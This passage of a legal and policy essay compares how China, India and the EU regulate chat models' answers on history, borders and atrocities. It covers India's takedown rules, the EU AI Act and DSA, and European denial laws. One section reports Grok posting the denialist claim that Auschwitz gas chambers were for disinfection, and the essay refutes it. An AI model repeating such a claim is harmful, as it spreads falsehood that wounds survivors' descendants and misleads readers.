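The list in Rule 3(1)(b) includes content that threatens India's unity or sovereignty or promotes religious enmity with intent to incite violence, and misinformation shared knowingly. It overlaps with the criminal law but makes the company responsible for acting before an offence is proven.

The three-hour limit used to be 36 hours. A short deadline makes sense for a fake video that could start a riot within hours, but the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas warns that companies may find the new deadlines impossible to meet in practice. The amendment also protects companies that remove too much, because they keep safe harbour when they take down synthetic content to comply with the rules (Bar & Bench, 2026).

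It is unclear what "removing" a chat reply would involve. As worded, the rule covers a reply that someone has stored or sent, not the model's ability to produce it again. The company can delete a stored conversation or disable a shared link, but the model may write the same sentence for the next person who asks. Those steps are unlikely to satisfy an official who has complained about the answer. Nobody can retrain a model in three hours, so the company would probably add a filter or a standing instruction. If written in a hurry, it could easily block a whole subject.

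Social media platforms already have a similar duty to use automated tools to find and block material that a legal order has restricted before. Manu Jain, a national secretary of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, challenged that rule in the Delhi High Court in November 2026, according to Webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (2026). He alleges that Meta has been restricting posts related to the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi.

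### Letters from the ministry

India's best-known dispute over a chat model's answer began in February 2024, when a user posted on X a conversation in which Google's Gemini stated that some experts had called Modi's policies fascist. Nover's *A warning from India* describes this as a mere synopsis of expert opinion. That is fair to the first half of the answer, but the second half presented the reasons as facts, including the governing party's "use of violence against religious minorities". Users also complained that Gemini had given more guarded answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, a comparison that amounts to an informal paired-prompt test.

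Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister and a member of Modi's party, replied that the answer directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) and several provisions of the criminal code, which he didn't specify. A critical opinion about a prime minister doesn't obviously fit any category the rule lists, but Google didn't contest the claim in court. The company said that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics.

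On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent platforms an advisory. It told them to make sure their AI models didn't allow unlawful content, bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections. It also told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" models to Indian users, to label such models as fallible, and to report back within 15 days. Startups protested, and Chandrasekhar said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms. A revised advisory on 15 March dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the warning labels and the instruction about bias.

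Because of a letter, India appeared for two weeks to have an approval system for chat models somewhat like China's. The instruction that remained afterwards forbids bias but doesn't say how to measure it, so giving views equal space, weighting them by evidence and weighting them by local opinion would all seem to comply.

The letter's legal force was also doubtful. MeitY's advisories have historically been non-binding, according to Mondaq, and companies could contest them or delay complying. On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed to change this. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) describes a new Rule 3(4) that would make compliance with its advisories, directions and guidelines part of the due diligence that safe harbour depends on. The ministry's stated aim is better compliance and an open, safe and accountable internet. The Global Network Initiative, which works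 on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, replied in the *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) that the draft risked expanding censorship and eroding due process. In August an official said the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the other draft amendments, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

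If such a rule had existed in March 2024, an intermediary that launched a model without permission during those two weeks would have risked losing its safe harbour. Companies would have had far less reason to wait for the ministry to reconsider.

A letter from India's IT ministry, MeitY, can work quickly. On 2 January 2026 the ministry wrote to X about sexualised images of women and children that users were making with Grok. It demanded an immediate stop, an audit of how Grok processes prompts, and a report within 72 hours. As Sinha (2026) recounts in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, X got two more days and replied on 7 January. Officials found the reply short on detail, and X then deleted images and accounts. The case has nothing to do with history, and few people would defend the images, but it shows how Indian enforcement works. The ministry makes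 a demand with a short deadline, the company risks losing safe harbour, and the two sides bargain without a judge.

### Who may decide what is true?

Indian judges have looked at the government's role in two sets of cases, and so far the government has lost one and won the other.

The first began in April 2023, when MeitY amended the IT Rules to provide for a government fact-check unit. If the unit identified something about the "business of the Central Government" as fake, false or misleading, social media companies had to make reasonable efforts not to host it. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and a magazine association challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

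The Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023* recounts that two judges split over the rule in January 2024. Justice G. S. Patel held that it let the government determine the truth about its own affairs. He found the term "misleading" entirely subjective, and reasoned that companies afraid of losing safe harbour would remove lawful posts. Justice Neela Gokhale thought that the challenge was premature because it rested on fears of misuse, and that the rule merely provided for a unit to identify false information. A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel that September, and the rule was struck down.

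The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case before three judges but refused to revive the rule in the meantime. The solicitor general, Tushar Mehta, said the government did not want to suppress humour, satire or criticism. When asked who decides what is fake, the government's side answered, according to The Wire, "when we see it, we know it is fake". The Chief Justice, Surya Kant, was sympathetic to the government's aim, observing that online misinformation can be dangerous and can damage public institutions, but he said any system for controlling it needs clear safeguards.

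The second set of cases concerns notices that content is *unlawful*. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes two ways the government can get a post removed. Section 69A of the Act allows it to issue blocking orders on specified grounds, under a procedure with its own safeguards. Under section 79(3)(b), a company that ignores an official notice of unlawful content may lose its safe harbour and become liable for that content. Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, an online portal set up by the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre.

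X argued in the Karnataka High Court that section 79 gives officials no power to order removals, and that they must use section 69A. Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected this in September 2025. He called Sahyog an instrument of public good and held that X, a foreign company, couldn't rely on a right to free speech that the constitution reserves for citizens. The next month MeitY restricted the power to send notices to officials who hold at least the rank of joint secretary, or deputy inspector general in the police, and required a more senior official to review the notices every month.

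X and DigiPub, an association of online news publishers, have appealed. According to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*, the Supreme Court halted those appeals and two Bombay cases on 22 July 2026 while it considers the government's request to take over all four. Nagaprasanna's ruling stands in the meantime. In a separate case, X asked the Gujarat High Court in August to modify a direction to join the portal, as LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reported.

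The Bombay and Karnataka rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because whether a statement is true and whether it is lawful are separate questions. How freely a model can answer under these rulings depends on the subject. India officially counted about 481,000 Covid deaths up to the end of 2021, while the World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million deaths from the pandemic over the same period, a figure the government disputes. Under the fact-check rule, a government unit could have labelled the higher estimate misleading. Without the rule, an official who dislikes a reply that mentions the estimate has to find a law the reply breaks, and there is no obvious one.

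Officials have much broader grounds for objecting to a model's account of religious history. A notice could allege that an account of a temple's destruction promotes enmity, without claiming that it is false, and the company would have three hours to remove or defend it. The law on enmity requires intent, but the company would have to respond before a trial could establish it. Justice Patel's worry about frightened companies therefore applies to notices about unlawful content too, even though he was ruling on a different power.

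Critics also object that the people affected often don't find out why their posts were removed. Singh (2026), in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, describes officials using section 79 to have posts removed with little transparency or legal recourse. In October, Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reported a High Court decision that telling affected users is essential to natural justice. MeitY has since partly addressed this objection. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that a ministry advisory asks platforms to share takedown notices with the users concerned, but does not cover blocking orders under section 69A.

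This remedy works for a journalist whose post is taken down. But if an official objects to a chat model's answer and the developer quietly adds an instruction to the model, there may be no post to restore or author to notify.

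## What does the EU require, and what does it leave to its member states?

EU law does not require a model to give any particular account of the past. The EU's output mandates cover labels, risk assessments and illegal content, and the member states decide most of what counts as illegal. A developer serving Europe therefore has to follow one set of EU procedures and up to 27 national laws on what people may say about history.

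### Labels and risk checks under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act of 2024 concerns uses of AI that could seriously hurt people, such as software that screens job applicants. Its main rules for chat require a service to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and require its provider to mark generated text as artificial in a way that other software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These rules started to apply in August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market got a few extra months to start marking their output.

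The EU's labelling rule covers text, which India's leaves out. But a label shows only that a machine wrote a sentence, so a false sentence about 1941 gets the same label as an accurate one.

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, must also publish a summary of their training text. The European Commission, the EU's executive, provides a template in which it asks them to name the top 10% of web domains by volume of content collected. A critic could use that list to look for slant, but would miss the state-media text that Waight and colleagues found copied onto other sites.

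Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and "harmful manipulation", which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A covert effort to have a model rewrite a country's history for millions of readers might qualify as harmful manipulation, but a careless paragraph about Ayodhya wouldn't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers manipulation.

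The Act's ban on AI "nudification" tools is the closest it comes to banning a type of answer. That ban took effect in the first week of December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). It covers sexual images, and the Act has no equivalent ban on answers about history.

### Which chatbots the Digital Services Act covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online services that carry other people's content. It defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law, or the law of any member state if that law complies with EU law. The EU can therefore enforce procedures for removing Holocaust denial without defining the offence itself. Companies that host content must let people report illegal material, and they can lose their protection from liability if they know about it and don't act quickly. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for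 acting, such as India's three-hour limit.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties once the Commission designates them. They must assess every year whether their design spreads illegal content or damages elections, public debate or fundamental rights. They must also reduce the risks they find and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

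The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, with duties that apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Digital Services Act, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

The designation depends on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that many conversations never involve a search in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They think ordinary chat might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but that remains open. When a student asks ChatGPT about the killings of Armenians in 1915, the DSA's risk rules cover the answer if the model used search, but might not if it relied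 on training alone.

Grok is built into X, which the Commission designated in 2023. Users can question it in public, and it replies in posts that anyone can read and share. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed Grok's risks. None of X's three annual risk reports includes such an assessment. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, and the investigation was still open in early December.

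| Duty | Smaller standalone chatbot | ChatGPT | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that it is AI and mark its text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of training text | Yes, by the model's developer | Yes | Yes, by xAI |
| Act on reports of illegal content | Probably only for what it hosts, such as shared conversations | Probably the same | Yes, for public posts |
| Assess and reduce risks under the DSA | No | By January 2027, at least for search | Yes, in Vergnolle's view |

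None of these requirements specifies what OpenAI should write about 1915. The company could try to protect public debate by giving each side equal space, following the evidence or refusing to answer, as long as it could defend its choice to an auditor. Approved outside researchers can request data from designated services, which could help them find out whether ChatGPT applies the same rules to two countries' histories.

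Vergnolle doubts that the Commission will do much about contested content if it can't secure consequences over images of child abuse, where almost nobody disputes the law. That is a fair worry about enforcement, but the Commission also has a good reason to hold back on history, because under the definition of illegal content it has to look to national law.

### A common minimum on denial

The EU's one shared rule about statements on past atrocities is in a 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia. It requires member states to punish anyone who publicly condones, denies or grossly trivialises genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The victims must have been a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, and the statement must be likely to incite violence or hatred against such a group. Member states must set the maximum prison sentence at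 one to three years or more.

Governments may narrow the offence to statements that are threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order. They may also limit punishment for denial and trivialisation to crimes that a court has established. The Decision covers the Nazi crimes defined in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the war, but it does not list later atrocities. National laws differ a good deal, whether they implement the Decision or predate it.

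In France, the Gayssot Act of 1990 made it a crime to dispute the existence of the crimes against humanity defined in the Nuremberg charter. The penalty is up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the statement was likely to stir up hatred. Since 2017 French law has also punished outrageous denial or trivialisation of other genocides and crimes against humanity, but only if a French or international court has convicted someone for them. In December 2024 a Paris court fined the writer Charles Onana over passages about the Rwandan genocide in one of his books.

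Since 1994, Germany's criminal code has expressly punished public denial of the Nazi genocide with up to five years in prison if the statement could disturb the public peace. In 2022, parliament added an offence of denying or grossly trivialising other genocides and war crimes. It carries up to three years and applies only if the statement could also incite hatred or violence. An exception protects teaching, research and reporting, so a model should be able to explain what deniers claim, and why they are wrong, without breaking the law.

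The German Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994 that Holocaust denial is a demonstrably false statement of fact, which free speech doesn't protect. It has required more of prosecutors in cases of trivialisation. In June 2018 it let stand a prison sentence for Ursula Haverbeck, who had repeatedly denied the gassings at Auschwitz. On the same day it overturned another man's conviction, because the lower courts had not shown that his belittling of Nazi crimes threatened the peace.

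*Poland.* Polish law punishes denial of Nazi and communist crimes. In 2018 parliament also introduced up to three years in prison for anyone who publicly, and contrary to the facts, held the Polish nation or state responsible for Nazi crimes. Supporters had a real grievance, since foreign politicians and newspapers kept referring to "Polish death camps" when they meant German camps in occupied Poland. Israel's government and many historians feared that the law would frighten researchers studying Poles who killed or betrayed Jews. Parliament dropped the criminal penalty that June but kept a civil claim for damage to the nation's reputation, which the state's Institute of National Remembrance and private organisations can bring.

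This law could become relevant when someone asks a model about Jedwabne, a town where hundreds of Jews were killed in July 1941. The institute's own investigators concluded that Poles had carried out the massacre with German encouragement, so an answer that says this is accurate. Blaming "the Poles" as a nation would be a bad inference from that finding, and for a few months in 2018 a person who published such an answer might have committed a crime.

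All three laws forbid certain statements but don't require any. A model that refused every question about Auschwitz would break none of them, whereas it would fail China's standard if it refused too many ordinary questions about the country's history. On the Holocaust, complying with local law also happens to agree with weighting views by evidence. A reply that gave denial equal space as a serious rival view would misrepresent the evidence and could well be illegal in France.

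### What the courts have allowed

The European Court of Human Rights belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, but all EU members must follow its judgments against them. The court has treated Holocaust denial quite differently from disputes over the 1915 killings of Armenians.

French courts convicted Roger Garaudy, a French philosopher, over a book that disputed the Nazi genocide and the gas chambers. He complained that they had violated his freedom of expression, but in *Garaudy v France* (2003) the European Court of Human Rights declared the complaint inadmissible. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids people to use its freedoms to destroy the rights of others, and the court held that his denial did that. It reasoned that denying clearly established facts such as the Holocaust is not historical research, because its purpose is to rehabilitate the Nazi regime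 and accuse the victims of falsifying history.

Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, told audiences in Switzerland in 2005 that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie". He didn't deny the massacres and deportations, only that they amounted to genocide. A Swiss court convicted him. In *Perinçek v Switzerland* (2015), the Grand Chamber, the highest panel of the European Court of Human Rights, ruled by ten votes to seven that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The majority found that he was speaking on a matter of public interest and had not called for hatred or violence. They saw no sign that his words had raised tensions in Switzerland, and no rule of international law requiring Switzerland to punish him.

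The majority also declined to decide whether the killings were genocide because, they said, they had no authority to do so. A model would therefore misreport the case if it told a user that the Court had rejected the Armenian account. The Ayodhya judgment can be misread in the same way, because its ruling on one question looks like an answer to another.

France's Constitutional Council reached a related conclusion for different reasons. In 2001 the French parliament passed a one-sentence law publicly recognising the Armenian genocide. Eleven years later it voted to punish people who denied genocides that French law recognised. The Council struck down the new law on 28 February 2012, reasoning that parliament had itself recognised a crime and given it a legal label, and couldn't then punish citizens for contesting that finding.

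Together, these decisions leave a developer serving Europe fairly free to have a model describe the dispute over the 1915 killings of Armenians. The model can state that most historians of the subject regard the killings as genocide and that Turkey's government rejects the word. It can't safely present the existence of the Nazi gas chambers as a similar dispute.

### Why treat the Holocaust differently?

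The usual justification is that the facts are certain. The Nuremberg tribunal examined the Nazi crimes, German documents record them in detail, and no serious historian doubts them. This is a sound reason for a model to state the facts without hedging, but it doesn't apply only to the Holocaust. International tribunals have also established the genocides in Rwanda and at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, which is why the 2017 French law could cover the Rwandan genocide.

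Requiring a court's confirmation works badly for older crimes. No international court tried the organisers of the 1915 killings, and they are all dead now. If criminal law protects only what a court has confirmed, its protection depends partly on whether a suitable court existed at the time. The requirement may still be a sensible limit on prosecutors, but it is a poor guide to how confidently a model should write, because historians can establish a fact without a verdict.

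A stronger justification is that Holocaust denial nearly always accuses Jews of inventing or exaggerating their own murder. European judges therefore presume that it is antisemitic, whereas with other atrocities they look for evidence of hatred in the particular case. France's Constitutional Council made a similar argument when it upheld the Gayssot Act in 2016, calling denial of the Nazi crimes an incitement to racism and antisemitism in itself.

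The presumption fits what Holocaust deniers write. But denial of Srebrenica can be just as hostile to Bosnian Muslims, and a Bosnian could reasonably ask why prosecutors have to prove that hostility when judges presume it in Holocaust cases. A presumption also suits people better than models. A model may produce a denier's sentence without hostility, because it was trained on deniers' websites, but the sentence can hurt readers just as much.

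Judges also give weight to place. In Perinçek, they said that states that lived through the Nazi horrors have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from those horrors, and they saw no comparable link between Switzerland and the events of 1915. The seven dissenters objected that a genocide's significance shouldn't shrink with distance. They have a point, since genocide is a universal crime, but considering place makes some sense in a rule about public order, because the same speech can be more dangerous in one town than in another.

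Deferring to the country most closely connected with an event can also favour either account. For the 1915 killings of Armenians, that country is Turkey, where prosecutors investigated the historian Taner Akçam over his writing about the killings as genocide. A developer that followed this rule would adopt Germany's answer on the Holocaust and Turkey's on the killings of Armenians.

Some critics oppose all of these laws, and the UN's Human Rights Committee has objected generally to penalties for opinions about historical facts. Supporters of the laws answer that denial is a way of attacking living people. Both sides can agree that Auschwitz had gas chambers for killing people, so their dispute over punishment doesn't affect what a developer's model should write.

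### Grok's post about Auschwitz

French prosecutors had been looking into X for ten months when Grok wrote about Auschwitz. On 12 January 2025, a member of parliament and a senior official reported suspicions that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference, according to the Paris public prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025). X denied the allegation and accused the prosecutors of restricting free speech for political ends.

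On Monday 17 November 2025, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass executions. Holocaust deniers have long made this claim. The Nazis used Zyklon B to murder people at the camp, where more than a million people died, most of them Jews. Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still visible at 18:00 GMT on Wednesday, at least 42 hours later, and had been viewed a million times.

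The museum at Auschwitz publicised the post and argued with Grok in public. Three French ministers complained to the prosecutors, as heise's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* reported. The Human Rights League and SOS Racisme, two French campaign groups, announced complaints of their own. By that Wednesday the prosecutors had widened their inquiry to include the post and how Grok works. The European Commission called the post "repugnant" but didn't confirm that it would act. Poland had asked the Commission to investigate Grok in July, after the chatbot praised Hitler.

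In later posts, Grok wrote that its earlier reply was wrong and had been deleted, and it cited evidence that the gas chambers had killed more than a million people (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*). Those posts were more accurate, but they were new replies, so people who had seen the original might not have seen them. They also don't explain why the model wrote the original reply, and nobody outside the company can tell.

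On 3 February 2026 gendarmes searched X's Paris offices, with officers from Europol, the EU's police agency, present. Prosecutors invited Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the platform's managers in fact and in law, and summoned employees as witnesses for the same week. The offences under investigation included denial of crimes against humanity, complicity in spreading images of child abuse, sexual deepfakes and tampering with a data system (Parquet de Paris, 2026). X called the search "staged" and denied wrongdoing, and Musk called it a political attack (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*).

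Turki (2026) reported in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* that Musk did not attend his interview. Neither he nor Yaccarino was obliged to attend, according to Bernama's *FRANCE OPENS JUDICIAL PROBE INTO MUSK AND X AFTER INTERVIEW NO-SHOW* (2026). The US Justice Department also refused a French request for help, according to the Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry*.

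On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge. Parquet de Paris (2026) announced nine groups of suspected offences the next day and asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X Corp, X AI and X.AI Holdings, under formal investigation. If any of them ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The May step was only a request, though some American coverage called it an indictment, and formal investigation comes before any decision to hold a trial.

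*Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that at the end of August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book that was about to be published. That is the latest known position, and no court has ruled on whether the Auschwitz post was a crime. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the DSA for faults such as misleading blue checkmarks, not for anything Grok wrote.

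### Who answers for a sentence that no person wrote?

Prosecutors would have had an obvious suspect if a French person had typed the Auschwitz post, but because Grok generated it, they have several possible suspects and a weaker case against each.

A user who deliberately gets a model to deny the Holocaust and then spreads the output looks much like an ordinary offender. xAI took a similar view when it sued a user it accuses of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). But someone who asks an honest question about Auschwitz and gets a false answer has done nothing wrong.

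The DSA's hosting exemption covers information that a *user* of the service provides. X could argue that it merely hosts posts, but the exemption fits Grok's replies badly, because X and xAI belong to the same group and the group's model wrote them. The Calcutta High Court took a similar view of ChatGPT, provisionally treating it as an active participant. Wery (2026), in *Le point sur … la responsabilité de l'hébergeur*, observes that courts have been getting tougher on platforms that claim to be hosts. Godard (2026), in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, relays unconfirmed reports that French magistrates might treat X as a co-author of what its users post. That would be a much bigger change, and the prosecutors don't need it for their case over Grok's replies.

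That leaves the developer and its managers, who are difficult to prosecute for this offence under French law. For crimes of publication, prosecutors normally pursue the person in charge of the publication first and then the author, and companies are generally exempt from criminal liability. The rule is based on the assumption that someone could have checked the words before publication, but nobody at X checks Grok's replies. Yaccarino is an especially unlikely suspect for the Auschwitz post because she left in July 2025, four months before it appeared. The prosecutors may want her for other parts of the case.

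Their wording suggests that they see the difficulty. They allege complicity over the images of child abuse, but over Auschwitz they allege denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated" by Grok, which implies that someone used the model to commit the offence, and they don't specify who.

German criminal law punishes only deliberate acts unless a statute provides otherwise, so a prosecutor there would also have to show that someone meant the model to deny the Holocaust, or at least accepted that it would. The delay after publication may be easier to prosecute than the sentence itself, because a manager who learned on the Monday that the post was up and understood what it was would have chosen to leave it there until Wednesday night.

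Civil courts have an easier task, because they can order a company to stop without finding anyone guilty. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court provisionally barred xAI from spreading a false statement by Grok about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. Campact was an identifiable victim with a reputation to defend. New EU rules on defective products cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under them, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a false paragraph about Auschwitz will rarely cause any of those.

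## Can one answer be lawful in all three places?

A developer would save a lot of work by giving each disputed question one answer that is lawful in China, India and the EU. It can do this for many questions about history, but not for a map of the border between China and India, because each country's law requires a line that the other's forbids.

The three systems differ in what they require and in when anyone checks.

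| | China | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Avoid banned content and, in practice, affirm the official account of many national subjects | Avoid unlawful content, and affirm the official border on maps | Manage risks and label AI text; avoid denial where national law punishes it |
| Timing of checks | Mostly before release, through an assessment and filing | After release, through complaints, notices and prosecutions | Some documentation before release, then risk assessments and complaints |
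| Who decides what is true | The government, through laws, templates and regulators | Unsettled; judges struck down a government fact-check unit, and the government has appealed | Mostly nobody official; parliaments and courts decide which denials are crimes |
| Does silence comply? | Only on some subjects | Yes | Yes |
| Main penalties | Suspension or blocking of the service | Loss of safe harbour; up to three years in prison for a person | Up to 6% of turnover for the largest services; prison for denial in some states |

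A model could refuse one question about the Himalayas in all three places, but China's limit on refusals means it could not refuse every question about borders, history and religion.

### A border with two official lines

China and India dispute two large areas. Aksai Chin, in the west, is a high desert that China controls and India claims. Arunachal Pradesh, in the east, is an Indian state that China claims as part of Tibet. The countries fought a war over the border in 1962.

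Suppose a user asks a chat model for a map of Asia with national borders. The Indian Parliament's *Criminal Law Amendment Act* (1961) requires that map to match the Survey of India's, which puts Aksai Chin and Arunachal Pradesh inside India. The Chinese State Council's map regulations, *地图管理条例* (2015), require the official Chinese template instead. DW's *China provokes India with a new official map* (2023) reported that the map China published that August put both areas inside China. India rejected the claims as baseless. China's foreign ministry called the map a "normal exercise of sovereignty", according to Outlook India (2023).

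A single line must put Arunachal Pradesh in either India or China, so no line can satisfy both countries' laws. A border drawn where soldiers stand breaks both, India's in the west and China's in the east.

| Map | Aksai Chin | Arunachal Pradesh | Lawful in India? | Lawful in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's official border | India | India | Yes | No |
| China's official border | China | China | No | Yes |
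| Actual control | China | India | No | No |
| Dotted claim lines | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not |
| No national borders | Unmarked | Unmarked | Probably | Probably |

EU law permits all five answers. Only the borderless map has a fair chance of being lawful in all three places, but it is useless to someone who asked where the border is.

Mapmakers' usual compromise on a disputed border is a dotted line, and the United Nations recently tried something similar. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Map Sparks Row Over Arunachal, Aksai Chin Claim Lines* (2026) describes a UN world map, dated 1 July, with separate Indian and Chinese claim lines around Arunachal Pradesh and Aksai Chin. India had just backed a UN resolution promoting maps that show the continents at their true relative sizes. But it insisted that maps show its own territory as its official map does, according to Free Press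 Journal's *New UN World Map Shows Arunachal Pradesh, Aksai Chin As Separate Regions* (2026). Prokerala's *'Won't be tolerated, UN should take note'* (2026) quotes a spokesman for India's governing party calling the UN map "extremely objectionable".

None of this is a court ruling. A defence lawyer could argue that a map with both claim lines conforms because it includes the Survey's line. The argument looks weak, because the Survey's maps don't mark these areas as disputed. When the home minister introduced the map offence in 1989, he told the Rajya Sabha that showing incorrect boundaries amounted to "indirectly questioning the frontiers", which a dotted line does by marking them as disputed.

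China's rules are more flexible about other countries' disputes. The Chinese government's *公开地图内容表示规范* (2023), which sets out what public maps must show, requires maps with foreign borders to treat Kashmir as disputed between India and Pakistan. Detailed maps must draw and label the ceasefire line, mark which side each country "actually controls", and show Srinagar as an ordinary city instead of a regional capital. Such a map is a reasonable example of attribution without endorsement, but publishing it in India would be an offence. The rules allow no such treatment of China's own claims. They are valid for five years, and the Guizhou Department of Natural Resources' *2026年省级测绘地理信息综合监管服务实施方案* still lists them among the grounds for inspections.

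China's official review of a map normally takes up to 20 working days, or seven if the map illustrates the news, while a chat model draws one in seconds. A developer could comply most easily by having the model fetch a map that has already been approved, since *地图审核管理规定* (2006), from China's Ministry of Land and Resources, exempts direct use of approved maps from review. It also exempts simple maps, such as metro plans and street maps, so most users who want a map would never need one reviewed.

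A written answer avoids most of the conflict. A model could write that China controls Aksai Chin and India claims it, while India governs Arunachal Pradesh and China claims it. That sentence is probably lawful in India, like a written description of Kashmir, and China's map rules don't apply to it. A provider in China might still worry about the ban on content that harms national unity, but Beijing has negotiated with Delhi over this border for decades, so describing it as unsettled is much safer than describing Taiwan that way. Choosing a name is harder, because China calls the eastern area Zangnan, or southern Tibet. Giving both names would help, since a Chinese official may read a text that uses only "Arunachal Pradesh" as accepting India's claim.

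So a text answer is probably lawful in India and the EU, and possibly in China. No regulator or court appears to have tested one.

### Taiwan, Auschwitz and 1915

The laws conflict on the Himalayan border because two states each impose a requirement. On most other subjects, only one of the three legal systems imposes a requirement, and the other two allow answers that meet it.

| Question | China | India | EU | Result |
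|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the Himalayan border | Official Chinese line | Official Indian line | No rule | Conflict |
| Taiwan's status | Part of China | No rule | No rule | The laws differ |
| Were there gas chambers at Auschwitz? | No special rule | No special rule | Denial is a crime in several states | One answer serves |
| Were the 1915 killings of Armenians genocide? | No special rule | No special rule | Mostly open to debate | One answer serves |

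China's laws make it risky for a model to present Taiwan's status as an open question, but neither Indian nor EU law requires it to take a position. A reply stating as fact that Taiwan is part of China would therefore be lawful in all three places. Readers in Delhi and Berlin would not learn from it that this is one side's claim, or that Taiwan elects its own government. If developers look only for an answer that is lawful everywhere, users in every country will get the one that satisfies the strictest government.

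The same thing happens with charts. Under the 2023 rules, Chinese maps must show Taiwan as a province and Taipei as a provincial capital. A map of life expectancy, for example, must include figures for Taiwan or a note that they are temporarily missing. An older notice, the State Bureau of Surveying and Mapping's *关于加强网上地图管理的通知* (2005), criticised websites for colouring Taiwan differently from the mainland, because this could make readers think there were two countries. Anyone can lawfully publish a Chinese-style chart in Europe, so a company with one global template has a legal reason to choose the Chinese style.

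A model can lawfully state in all three places that the Nazis murdered people in gas chambers at Auschwitz. Chinese and Indian law don't prohibit the statement, and the European laws punish only denying or belittling the crime.

*The Armenians.* A model can give both the historians' view and the Turkish government's objection in all three places. Flat denial is less safe within the EU, even after the Perinçek ruling, because Cyprus made denying this genocide a crime in 2015. Giving both views could still be legally risky in Turkey, where the criminal code punishes insults to the Turkish nation and prosecutors have used that offence against writers who discussed the killings as genocide. Adding one more deployment country can thus create a conflict over a question that was easy to answer.

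### How far does each law reach?

Two conflicting laws are a problem for a developer only if both apply to the same answer, and the Chinese and Indian map laws mostly don't. The Chinese regulations cover maps for the public inside China, and India's best-known action against a foreign app, Ablo, concerned what people in India could download. An American developer can therefore show users in each country the map that country's law requires.

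A Chinese developer has fewer options. The Ministry of Land and Resources' rules also require approval for maps intended for publication or display abroad, and officials approve only maps with the official Chinese border. If Alibaba wanted its Qwen model to draw national maps for users in Mumbai, the rules seem to require approval from Beijing, and the approved maps would be illegal in India. Alibaba's safest course would be not to offer the feature.

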